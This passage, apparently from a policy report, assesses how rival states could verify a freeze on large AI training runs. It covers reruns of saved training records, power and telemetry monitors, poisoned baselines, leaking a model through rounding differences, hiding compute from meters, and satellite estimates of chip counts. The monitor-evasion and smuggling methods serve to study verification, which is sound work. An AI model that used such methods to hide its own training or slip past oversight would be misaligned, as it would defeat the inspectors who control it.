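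For a training run, the operator saves the model's parameters at intervals. The facility starts from one saved copy, repeats the training steps on the same data, and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. Ansari reviews several such protocols and concludes that they still need research. A developer might design data or code so that a false record passes the partial rerun. Baker and colleagues list detecting this as another open problem.

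Random sampling keeps the cost down. If a fraction p of the records is false, the probability that k challenges find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 challenges have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. But sampling can only test records that exist. A run that left no record would show up only as missing chip-hours, so the accounting of chip-hours must also be sound.

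Harack and colleagues propose the jointly verified data centre for this step. B brings the model and its data, A can bring tests that it wants to keep secret from B, and only the verdict leaves the building. They acknowledge that nobody can verify the entire structure of a leading-edge chip without destroying it, so it is difficult to find chips that both states trust, and a state that had tampered with the chips might steal the other's models. To get around this, Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the facility could use the same type of chip as the operator, and the parties would rely on taps to control what left the facility.

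### When the results do not match

An honest operator can still fail the comparison. Chips round off numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes a word in the model's output. The facility could tolerate small differences, but the operator could then hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape this way. In a cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The 100,000-chip cluster would need nearly five days. This is a worst case, and software that makes inference exactly repeatable could prevent much of the leakage. Cankaya and colleagues cite a version that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026.

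Breakdowns also leave gaps in the record. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, the 100,000-chip cluster would have nearly 50 a day and more than 1,400 during the freeze. Most would be genuine, but an operator could stage a few to hide other activity.

Inspectors would therefore have to treat a mismatch as a reason to investigate. They could repeat the calculation on another machine and challenge neighbouring records to see whether the fault was isolated. If doubt remained, they could ask for more of the operator's files, interview its engineers or visit the site. Each of these steps would expose more of B's work. Harack and colleagues suggest that an agreement could reserve human judgement for cases where automated checks give ambiguous results.

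B might refuse to go further. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define refusal as a procedural violation and presume that it conceals a real one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. This rule could backfire in a crisis because B might be refusing only to protect itself.

### Separating inference from training

Rerunning declared jobs is the most direct way to tell permitted from prohibited work, but it requires the inspected state to send its models and data to the joint facility. Scher and Thiergart think a cruder method is promising because it needs no access to code. Operators would divide a cluster into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could still carry text, which takes little capacity, but it would hinder training a model across groups, because the chips would have to exchange corrections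 to all the model's parameters.

With Cankaya and colleagues' figures of 2,000 tokens per second per chip and 200 bytes per token, a group of 128 chips needs a link of about 50 megabytes per second to send its output. Sending one set of training corrections for a model with 10^12 parameters, at two bytes each, would take 11 hours over that link, and a training run needs many thousands of such exchanges.

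This method will probably not work for long, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a "Compute Pause Button" for stopping large training runs worldwide. The paper cites DeepMind research in which training across separate sites needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. That reduction would cut the 11 hours to under seven minutes. Reinforcement learning is another problem because the attempts that a model generates in this stage are often text, so a link that can carry answers to customers can also carry these attempts.

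The MIRI draft initially relies on inspectors with continuous physical access to tell inference on existing models apart from training new ones. Chips with built-in monitoring would later reduce the number of inspections. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms.

Baker and colleagues would verify only workloads that use thousands of chips for several months. This protects ordinary users, but it may miss violations during a short freeze, because 10,000 chips can finish the last tenth of a training run in 29 days.

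### Classified and military sites

None of the designs fully solves the problem of a data centre that a state will not open to inspection. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres built in shipping containers. Inspectors would check and seal a container, and the armed forces could then move it to an undisclosed location while some form of monitoring continued. They also raise the possibility of delaying verification, so that A would learn about a job only once it was no longer sensitive. The hash method suits such delays, because the operator commits to a record when the job runs and A can challenge it months later.

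A delayed check might deter a government that expected to face consequences later, but it couldn't stop a violation during the freeze.

States could also exempt classified sites. They might agree to cap the number of exempt chips, though A would then need inspectors or good intelligence to count them. If the MIRI draft's 16-chip limit applied to such sites, the armed forces would have to admit monitors or do without large clusters of their own.

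Harack and colleagues expect that even after five years of serious effort, states could verify detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent. A freeze on large training runs avoids this difficulty because it does not regulate those weapons.

### What could start in days, months or years

Ansari grades the 20 mechanisms from usable now to speculative and finds that those best suited to a multilateral treaty are mostly the least mature. Physical inspection is the main exception. The grades are based on one author's reading of published work, without a formal survey of experts. The table below combines these grades with estimates from the other papers.

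| Time needed | Measure | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Switching chips off and sealing their power or network connections | Rough guess, not a published estimate |
| Days to weeks | Interviews and whistleblower lines | Baker and colleagues say they need relatively little preparation; the number of days is a guess |
| Days to weeks | Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Scher and Thiergart say immediately, given access; the time for travel and permissions is a guess |
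| Several months | Recording devices outside the chips | Harack and colleagues, as an optimistic figure |
| Under a year | Slow links between groups of chips | Al Ramiah and colleagues, citing Scher and Thiergart |
| Within a year | Software that makes chips stop or slow down without a renewed licence | Al Ramiah and colleagues, citing earlier work |
| Under two years | Design and testing of one type of secure enclosure for existing chips | Scher and Thiergart |
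| Up to five years | Verified rules for computing in data centres | Harack and colleagues |
| Six to eight years or more | Metering circuits in new chips, including the time for those chips to spread | Ansari, citing earlier work |

Several of these figures come from the same few sources, so they don't confirm one another. A device may also be ready long before a working verification system. Harack and colleagues think engineers could produce recording devices in months but do not consider rules for data-centre computing verifiable today.

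The secure enclosure would hold an AI chip and a small processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. Each result would carry a receipt showing how much computation went into it, so adding up the receipts would give the total FLOP used to produce a finished model. If someone forced the enclosure open, it would erase its secret keys or disable the chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect such enclosures to need several years of research, longer than Scher and Thiergart estimate for one version.

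Building the same functions into new chips would take longest. Harack and colleagues note that it might need cooperation from companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, and that outsiders would find it very hard to confirm that the new circuits had no secret purpose. Ansari thinks perfect protection against tampering is unnecessary. It may be enough if tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find, because even a powerful state could not easily modify thousands of chips one by one. A backdoor added at the factory is a greater danger because it would affect every chip in the production run.

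Licences could work sooner, since chip makers could add them to existing chips through a software update. Each chip would receive a computing budget and need permission to continue once it had used that up. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate the software version as easy to introduce but weak against tampering. Ansari also sees a political problem, because whoever controls the licences can switch off another country's chips. Some designs would require a majority of several governments to approve decisions, but nobody has worked out the details. Few states would want a rival to have any part in those decisions during a military confrontation.

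In the first weeks of an unprepared freeze, then, the parties could do little more than switch chips off and check that they stayed off. Inspectors would not have to find out what the chips were computing, but they would have to switch off a large share of them. To prevent the 100,000-chip cluster from finishing the last tenth of a run within 30 days, they would have to seal slightly more than 90% of it, and its customers would lose most of their service.

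### Drafting the agreement before the crisis

States could at least have the text of an agreement ready. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements that governments draft in calm periods and adopt when a shock makes cooperation possible. Its precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Governments were able to agree on the amendment relatively quickly because a US-led draft had been ready for years.

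Wilkinson and colleagues set three conditions for such a draft. States must agree on its core, including the main obligations and a general approach to compliance. The rest should be modules that governments can adapt to the crisis. The organisations that will carry out the agreement must be ready to use existing enforcement mechanisms. States could leave the most contentious questions about enforcement, costs and limits on sovereignty until the agreement enters into force.

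Those contentious questions make up most of an agreement to limit compute. A draft that required verification but didn't say who could enter which building would leave the hardest bargaining for the first week of the crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves write that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights (the parameters) and training processes. They also see no incentive for the United States to constrain its AI industry through international agreements. The Kigali precedent is of limited help because a state can phase down refrigerants without opening its intelligence agencies' computers to inspection.

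This objection is weaker against modest terms. Counting chips and sealing power connections would not expose any weights. Hashes would not either, though rerunning a job would bring the weights into the joint facility. Negotiators could therefore draft the agreement in stages, with sealed shutdowns and chip counts first, traffic recording second and reruns last. Governments might accept the first stage in advance and leave the others undecided.

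Wilkinson and colleagues say that the use of even a good draft would depend on political will at the time. They expect crises to produce lasting agreements mainly when the harm is undeniable and falls on all the major powers, and they blame the weak international response to COVID-19 partly on disputes over its origin. A naval standoff between two AI powers would involve even less of the shared threat that they consider necessary. An AI accident that damaged both countries would fit these conditions better.

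Some preparations would be useful in any kind of crisis. Governments could agree on what counts as a training run, list the sites that inspectors would visit first and test the seals. Operators could deposit hashes of their largest unfinished runs with a neutral body without waiting for an agreement. The deposits would not prove that an operator had declared everything, but they would commit it to an account of those runs before a crisis gave it a reason to change that account.

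## Laboratory tests of ways to monitor AI chips

Even with deposited hashes, inspectors would need evidence of what the chips are doing. One possible source is the electric current a chip draws, which follows different patterns when the chip trains a model, answers users' questions or sits idle. An inspector can measure the current by clamping a sensor around the power cable, without touching the chip's software. In 2026, several researchers tested how well such measurements identify a chip's work, including work the operator tries to disguise.

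### Two ways to recognise prohibited work

A classifier learns from labelled examples. Engineers record chips doing permitted and prohibited work, and software finds the patterns that separate the two. The engineers can include examples of disguised training, but the classifier may still miss a disguise they did not anticipate.

A signature check is built only from recordings of permitted work, so nobody has to predict how an operator might cheat. The operator declares what a chip will do, inspectors record the chip's current while it does that work, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the current stops resembling those recordings. To avoid an alarm, hidden training has to resemble the declared work, which is harder than merely looking unlike training. However, an alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, so an undeclared weather simulation would also set it off.

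### Classifiers and unfamiliar disguises

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested a classifier on one Nvidia H200, a data-centre AI chip. They clamped a probe around the chip's power cables and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, although each test used models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in current when the chip updated the model's parameters.

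They then disguised training in four ways and tested the classifier on each disguise after showing it only the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of them. The fourth hid brief updates to a small part of a model among long stretches of inference, and detection fell to between 48% and 88%. Adding a rule to detect the drop in current raised this to at least 98%. But Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for that disguise, so this result does not show that the classifier would detect training disguised in a new way.

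The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. On the 100,000-chip cluster described earlier, a disguised 29-day run would take about 40 to 94 days, too long to finish within a 30-day freeze. But a 10^26 FLOP run that was already 90% complete when the freeze began could still finish during it, in about three days openly or four to nine days under disguise.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took readings once a second from sensors that Nvidia already builds into its chips. They recorded nine values, including power, temperature and memory use, while running 1,404 jobs on nine types of chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and misclassified about 3% of the other work as training.

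Rahman and Tajdari also ran five rounds in which they invented new ways to disguise training and then retrained the classifier on them. The classifier always caught a disguise once it had seen examples. Against disguises it had not seen, it was right 92.2% of the time on average. The hardest disguises came from the last round, when the evader could study the classifier's inner workings, and the classifier caught only 43% to 87% of the training. Excluding these disguises, the average was 95.2%. Training spread over several chips was much easier to catch, at 99.6% or better, in tests on machines with up to eight chips. This is encouraging for a limit on large runs, which need thousands of chips working together.

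The built-in sensors' readings reach the inspector through software that the operator controls, so an operator could replay readings from an innocent job while training a model. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will prevent this. Until then, State A could not rely on such readings from State B's own data centres. The readings may be more useful in State C, where firms from both rivals rent chips. A customer does not control the system that reads the sensors, so the data centre's owner could check whether a customer was training a model, provided that A and B trusted the owner.

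### A check fitted only to declared work

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, ran what he believes is the first test of a signature check based on measurements from outside the chip. He used one Nvidia H200 NVL and a language model with 168 million parameters. The probe was a Rogowski coil, a loop around the supply cable that senses changes in current. He assumed that the operator could run any software but could not touch the probe. He recorded 23.4 hours of measurements.

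Kimpson's software cuts a recording into five-second windows and describes each by 25 features, such as how much of the variation in current occurs at each frequency. It then uses an isolation forest, a set of 500 decision trees that split the data at random. Unusual windows get high scores because it takes few splits to separate them from the rest. Kimpson fitted the forest to three kinds of declared work: reading users' prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The monitor scores a new window every second and sounds an alarm when three of five consecutive windows score above a threshold.

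The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also hid bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, in a day of recordings. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that he scored. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, excluding 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

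These results are strong, but the test was favourable to the detector in some respects. All the hidden episodes used the same method, alternating training with inference. Kimpson did not adapt his disguises to the detector, as a determined state would, and he did not test the kind of disguise that most reduced detection in the other two studies. The margin was also thin. The alarm threshold was 0.629, the best-hidden run never scored below 0.658, and some honest windows scored higher than 0.658.

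| | Measurement | Chips | Result without disguises | Result against unfamiliar disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on the power cables | One H200 | 97% accuracy | At least 99% caught for three; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with the extra rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Sensors inside the chip | Nine types of Nvidia chip | 98.2% accuracy across all jobs, disguised ones included | 92.2% on average; 43–87% for the hardest |
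| Kimpson | Probe on the power cable | One H200 | One alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | At least 99.9% of windows flagged for five disguises |

The percentages measure different things, so the table does not rank the methods.

### How a baseline can fail

A signature check depends on its baseline, the recordings of permitted work. Kimpson divided his baseline into two parts. He trained the forest on one part to recognize declared work. He used the other part, recorded on a different day, to set the alarm threshold at the level that 5% of its windows exceeded. He then tried omitting recordings from each part or adding ones that did not belong.

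When both parts contained only text generation, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time that the chip sat idle. Inspectors would soon notice that such a monitor was useless.

Other mistakes don't show in the monitor's output. When Kimpson left idle recordings out of the learning part but kept them in the threshold part, the forest scored idling so high that the threshold ended up well above its proper level. The monitor then missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms during declared work, so the chip would have looked compliant to inspectors.

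An operator could deliberately cause the same failure by briefly training a model while inspectors recorded the baseline. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold, or 90 seconds in 30 minutes, the monitor missed a training run that shared the chip with inference.

Inspectors can test a monitor by openly running some training and checking that an alarm goes off. This test would have exposed the monitor with the missing idle recordings, which flagged only 0.17% of open training, but not the one with the dishonest baseline, which flagged more than 99% of open training and still missed the hidden run. A useful test therefore has to closely resemble hidden training, so inspectors need some idea of how an operator might cheat.

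A baseline can also be too narrow. In a rough check, Kimpson built baselines from about four minutes of a single inference run. These baselines flagged 29% of honest inference on other days and 11% of the rest of the same run. His main baseline, which covered several days, did much better. He likens the problem to nuclear warhead verification, where inspectors who compare a weapon with a reference item must first establish that the item is genuine.

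### Inspectors without a baseline

In a crisis, inspectors may have no baseline they trust. By the first day of the freeze, State B's engineers would have controlled the chips for years, so any baseline that State A's inspectors recorded would show whatever B chose to run. To be sure the recording contained no training, the inspectors would need another way to see what the chips were doing, which would make the monitor largely unnecessary.

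Recording a baseline could also take too long. Kimpson's recordings of text generation span five days. By the earlier estimate, governments can stop a run on 200,000 chips before it crosses the ceiling only if an alarm comes within about four days.

The parties could record baselines in calm periods, but an operator who later introduced a new kind of work would need a new recording. In wartime, B might introduce new kinds of work often and for good reasons, and each change would give it another chance to corrupt the baseline.

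Alternatively, inspectors could bring a classifier that engineers had trained elsewhere. Kimpson tested this by rebuilding two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their published data and applying them to his own recordings. The version trained on examples of disguised training caught every training run that shared the chip with inference, but it also labelled all the honest prompt-reading as training. The version trained without those examples mislabelled only 2.4% of the prompt-reading, but it missed one hidden run completely. The comparison is not a fair test of their method, because his equipment differed from theirs and he could not fully reproduce their accuracy. But it shows that inspectors could not know in advance whether a classifier trained elsewhere would raise false alarms or miss hidden training. During a mobilisation, the first version might lead inspectors to accuse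 B of a violation whenever its customers submitted long documents.

Chips that are supposed to be switched off need no such baseline, because any substantial current would be suspicious. This is another reason to begin an unprepared freeze with sealed shutdowns.

### False alarms across 100,000 chips

One alarm in 8.8 hours sounds rare. But if 100,000 independent monitors each had that rate, they would together raise

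100,000 ÷ 8.825 ≈ 11,300 alarms per hour

or about eight million during a 30-day freeze. If an inspector needed ten minutes to look into each one, nearly 1,900 inspectors would have to be at work around the clock.

This is only an illustration, because it rests on a single alarm. The chip was also idle for 8.35 of the 8.825 hours, including when the alarm occurred. Kimpson monitored less than half an hour of declared inference on the test day and recorded no alarms in that time, but a test that short is compatible with a true rate as high as 6.3 an hour, the upper end of a 95% confidence range. At that rate, 100,000 busy chips would raise 630,000 alarms an hour, though the true figure could be much lower.

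Governments would have to make a political choice about how many false alarms to tolerate, but none could investigate thousands an hour. Raising the threshold on every chip would reduce false alarms, but the small margin in Kimpson's results suggests that the monitors would soon start missing hidden training.

### Pooling the evidence

Inspectors could instead ignore isolated alarms and respond only when the total across many chips jumped. With 11,300 false alarms an hour, about 190 would begin in an average minute. If the false alarms were independent across chips, the count would rarely differ from that average by more than about 40. If 10,000 of the chips began the last tenth of a prohibited run, there would be 1,000 extra alarms within a minute even if only one monitor in ten detected it in that time.

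Kimpson did not test this, and his study used a single chip. The calculation fails if false alarms tend to occur together. A software update could change the current on thousands of chips in the same minute. If it set off 1% of the 100,000 monitors, it would produce 1,000 extra alarms, as many as the prohibited run. Conditions also varied between days in Kimpson's recordings, where the check flagged 0.1% of idle windows one day and 9% the next. An operator could also start a run gradually, so inspectors would have to count all active alarms as well as new ones.

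A meter on the whole building does some of the pooling automatically. During training, chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power demand rises and falls roughly once a second. With 10,000 chips in step, this swing is 10,000 times as large as one chip's, while unrelated fluctuations partly cancel out and grow only about a hundredfold.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed software to follow this rhythm as it drifts. In five-minute stretches of simulated data, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of stretches without training. It needs only two power readings a second.

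They then combined the evidence over a day. For each five-minute stretch they calculated p, roughly the share of honest stretches that look at least as much like training, and multiplied a running score by

1 ÷ (2√p)

The alarm goes off when the score passes 1,000. A stretch that looks more suspicious than 99% of honest stretches multiplies the score by five, so five of these in a row are enough. An ordinary honest stretch lowers the score. In 2,000 simulated honest days, the method raised three false alarms. At that rate, running a fresh test every day at 200 data centres would produce about nine false alarms during the freeze, close to the six in the earlier example.

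The method also caught 87% of the best-hidden runs within a day, but most of the others would have gone undetected however long the monitor watched. In a small experiment, an operator who hid a run this way needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model. The 100,000-chip cluster could still perform 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, but the resulting model would be only about as good as one trained with half as much compute without hiding the run.

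These results come from a model of a data centre, since measurements from whole sites are mostly proprietary. Some legitimate work, such as processing large batches of documents, may have a similar rhythm. The false-alarm rate again depends on successive errors being independent, which Kimpson and colleagues warn might not be the case at a real facility.

### How much computing a meter can miss

The freeze permits training runs below 10^26 FLOP, so inspectors need to know how large a run is as well as recognise that it is training. In principle, they could estimate its size from total energy use, because every operation consumes some energy.

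Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how well this works on Nvidia A100 chips. The energy per operation depends on the numbers a chip is processing and on their format. An operator could therefore do its declared work cheaply and spend the saved energy on hidden work. The most it could hide is

H = [(r_high − r_low) × D + E] ÷ r_hidden

where D is the number of declared operations, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that each could use, E is the uncertainty about the energy the chip uses when it is not computing, and r_hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation could use. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The declared operations used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, and the cheapest hidden operations about half a picojoule.

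With these values, the theoretical worst case is that a power meter misses hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the chip could do in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a simpler, faster format. In a demonstration, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 times the chip's capacity without raising its total energy use. The simpler format is poorly suited to training a leading model, but the worst case is still 0.66 when hidden work has to use the declared format. If that applied to the whole 100,000-chip cluster, the meter could miss enough computing in 30 days to finish the last tenth of a run more than six times over.

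Rerunning the declared work to find out how much energy it needs would reduce the worst case from 1.16 to about 0.34, but only if inspectors also knew the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet establish from outside. Without the clock speed, the figure stays near 1. Under the most favourable assumptions, it drops to 0.059, which is too low for the 100,000-chip cluster to hide the last tenth of a run. However, one of those assumptions is that the hidden work resembles two workloads that the researchers measured.

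### Rerunning the work

Rerunning samples of declared work can also serve as a check on its own. Chips can round numbers differently, so the check must allow enough variation in the results for honest operators to pass, but not enough to hide cheating.

Su, Yao and colleagues (*OVIG*, 2026) measured this trade-off for post-training, in which a developer adapts an existing model. They compared gradients, the corrections chips calculate at each training step. To set the tolerance, they ran the same training honestly on different kinds of chips and recorded how far the gradients diverged. They tested ten GPUs on language, vision and image-generation models.

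When the training settings stayed the same, the check wrongly rejected honest work in fewer than 0.5% of cases. When the tolerance was reused with other data or other chips, the rate of wrongful rejection averaged 0.055% and was 1.1% at worst. The check caught every simple deviation tested, such as skipping some of the data or using coarser arithmetic. None of the tested changes designed to stay within the tolerance altered the model's behaviour as intended. Checking added 14.3% to the total computation, not counting the work of setting the tolerance.

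If the same error rates applied to the 3,200 challenges in the earlier sampling example, an honest operator would fail about two at the average rate and about 35 at the worst. Inspectors could rerun that many calculations, which is more manageable than investigating 11,300 alarms an hour.

However, Su and colleagues designed their system for a customer who hires a company to adapt a model, and rival states could not assume that all of its conditions would hold. Someone has to set the tolerance honestly before the work begins, a problem much like that of the trusted baseline, and a majority of the reviewers must be honest. The system does not keep the training data private during a dispute, and a military operator would probably refuse to hand its data over. Like any rerun, it would also miss an undeclared second run.

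*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the privacy problem and covers inference as well as post-training. The rerun takes place in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The model's parameters stay there, and the inspector receives only the verdict. These protected areas are too small for a large model, so the system divides the work into blocks and checks a random selection of them within a tolerance. The paper does not consider attacks on the protected hardware. A commercial customer may accept that omission, but a state probably would not if its rival had made the processor. The error rates that Su and colleagues measured are for training and may not hold for inference.

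### From one chip to a national fleet

Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters and ran on one chip. The model with 10^12 parameters in the earlier examples is about 6,000 times larger, and training it would involve thousands of chips that constantly communicate. The larger size might help inspectors, because Rahman and Tajdari found training on several chips easier to detect and because a large run has a stronger rhythm. But Kimpson did not test whether one probe could monitor several chips, and building and guarding 100,000 separate probes would be a large task.

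A real data centre also does far more varied work. Kimpson's declaration covered one model doing three things, while a cloud company may serve hundreds of models to customers whose demands change by the hour. The baseline would have to include every kind of work, and Kimpson did not measure how much this would increase the recording effort or the rate of false alarms. If operators could declare only broad categories, the check would have to accept a wider range of patterns, and hidden training would have more patterns to imitate.

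The chips would vary too. Kimpson used an H200 hosted by Amodo Design, as did Gargiulo and Kulp, and the power and telemetry studies used only Nvidia chips. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier remained at least 99.8% accurate on ordinary jobs when tested on a type of chip it had not been trained on, which suggests that results can carry over between Nvidia products. A Chinese fleet might rely partly on Huawei chips, which none of these studies tested.

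A monitor also covers only the chips that inspectors know about. If B kept 10,000 chips in an undeclared building, even perfect probes on every declared chip would not detect a run there. A would have to find the building by other means.

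## What can be observed without the inspected state's consent

State A can look for an undeclared building without State B's permission by photographing B's territory from space, reading public records, following shipments of chips and recruiting informants. Diplomats call a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence its national technical means. A could use them as soon as a freeze began, but they reveal much more about buildings and equipment than about what the chips are computing.

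### Five sources of outside evidence

Wasil and colleagues list five sources that could reveal unauthorised AI computing: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. They also suggest how a state might evade each one. The state could put a data centre underground and pump its heat into a lake, or place it inside a power plant to mask its energy use. It could also pay through shell companies, make its own chips and limit how many people know about the project.

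Since that list appeared in 2024, analysts have used some of these methods to publish estimates of computing capacity for named data centres, and customs records have pointed to large-scale smuggling. Whistleblowers may soon have more reason to come forward, because in May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to reward people who report breaches of chip export rules. The bill was still waiting in the House, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

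The biggest change is that the United States is now close to requiring location checks on the advanced chips it exports, whether or not the importing state agrees. Wasil and colleagues put automatic location tracking in a separate category because it needs chip manufacturers to cooperate.

### What satellites can see

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined what ordinary optical images show about large data centres. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, dated the stages of construction at one site and identified the equipment at another, then compared the images with company announcements, permits and utility records.

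The company Khazna was building a 100-megawatt (MW) data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A press release of 21 April 2025 described its steel structures as complete. However, an image from 3 April shows that builders had not finished the foundations, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", so the images do not prove that it lied. It had first promised to open the site by September 2025, and later gave December 2026 as the opening date for the initial phase.

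The other site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, which has about 200,000 AI chips. The local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 MW for one substation. The analyst inferred that another of similar size would supply about the same, and the utility's later announcement was consistent with this. Colossus is also a small example of compliance monitoring. xAI's permits covered 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

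Those turbines stood in the open, and the permits listed how many there should be. Someone checking a limit on training runs would have nothing so easy to count. The analyst also knew where both data centres were before looking at any images. The study concludes that optical images are better for following construction than for tracking activity at a finished site, and that finding even a very large data centre from images alone may not be feasible, because the buildings can look generic.

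Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines satellite images with permits and company statements in a public database of 96 AI data centres. These data centres have a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, the power available to computing equipment rather than cooling and lighting. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the database covered about 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. The world total is itself uncertain, so nobody can say exactly how much compute the database misses.

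Most of the sites are in the United States, where local governments often publish permits that list generators and planned buildings. A rival can therefore learn a good deal about American data centres from public records. The United States would have to rely more on satellites and intelligence to learn as much about a more secretive country.

### From an image to a number of chips

A satellite cannot photograph chips through a roof, so Epoch AI usually starts with the cooling equipment outside. Its calculation has two main parts:

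IT power = cooling units × capacity per unit ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × equipment overhead)

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting. The equipment overhead accounts for the electricity that memory, networking and other hardware use. Both overheads depend on judgements that add error.

| Step | How analysts do it | Uncertainty |
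|---|---|---|
| Identify the cooling equipment | Compare the shape of the units and the size of their fans | Mistaking condensers for cooling towers gave an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for one Microsoft site |
| Estimate cooling capacity | Compare fans and units with the specifications of hundreds of products | Up to a factor of two either way, judging by the specifications |
| Convert to IT power | Divide by the cooling overhead | Within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time |
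| Identify the chips | Use estimates of which chips the owner had bought by then | One site may hold several types |
| Calculate the number of chips | Divide IT power by the power each chip and its supporting equipment need | All the earlier errors, plus the possibility of empty racks |

The method can be accurate. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Where it had other reference values, its estimates fell between 77% and 118% of them. But it had adjusted the model using those values, so this was not an independent test. The companies also may not have been trying to mislead anyone, whereas B might be.

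The type of chip matters because some chips do much more work per watt than others. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 480 per megawatt. For Colossus 2, a newer site in Memphis, the estimates are 946 MW and 1.11 million H100-equivalents, or about 1,180 per megawatt.

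Suppose A's analysts estimate that a site in B has 120 MW of IT power, and the estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 either way. The true figure could then be anywhere from 86 MW, or about 41,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger's ratio, to 168 MW, or about 197,000 at Colossus 2's ratio. If each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, as in the earlier examples, a new run of 10^26 FLOP would take 71 days on the smaller cluster and 15 days on the larger one. The same image could therefore show a site that cannot break the limit during a 30-day freeze or one that could complete two such runs.

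Better information about purchases would narrow the range. If A knew that the site had the same mix of chips as Horinger, the estimate would fall to between 41,000 and 80,000 H100-equivalents, too few to complete a new run in 30 days. But even the smaller cluster could finish the last tenth of an existing run in about a week.

### Why a busy site does not reveal its work

Satellite images can show that a data centre is running. At Horinger, Epoch AI looked for coloured fringes around the cooling fans. Satellite cameras record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade appears in a different position in each colour. Cars parked outside and water vapour above the cooling towers were further signs of activity.

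None of this distinguishes training from inference. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, whatever they are computing.

The Federation of American Scientists study suggests thermal infrared images as a next step. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take them at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. These images might show how much heat a site gives off, but a training run that raised the load from 60% to 80% of power capacity would not look unusual, because large AI data centres typically average loads in that range. If a site stayed hot at night, when local customers were asleep, A might suspect training, but the site could be serving customers in another time zone or processing documents in bulk.

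Power readings can help identify AI training because its power use rises and falls about once a second. A satellite that passes over a few times a day would miss this pattern, so an observer would need frequent readings from the site's power supply. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could obtain electricity grid data through espionage, but they expect rough measurements to detect only large violations.

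Satellites would be more useful if B had agreed to switch its chips off. At the ratios above, 100,000 H100-equivalents need between 85 and 210 MW, and nearly all of that becomes heat that has to leave the building. Spinning fans or a hot roof would be a reason to question B's compliance. A partial shutdown would be harder to check, because the remaining chips would still need cooling.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

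Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips and their supply chain instead of relying on the detection of secret data centres, partly because developers could spread one training run across many sites. An accountant for State A would calculate

unexplained stock = chips made or imported − chips exported or scrapped − chips at known sites

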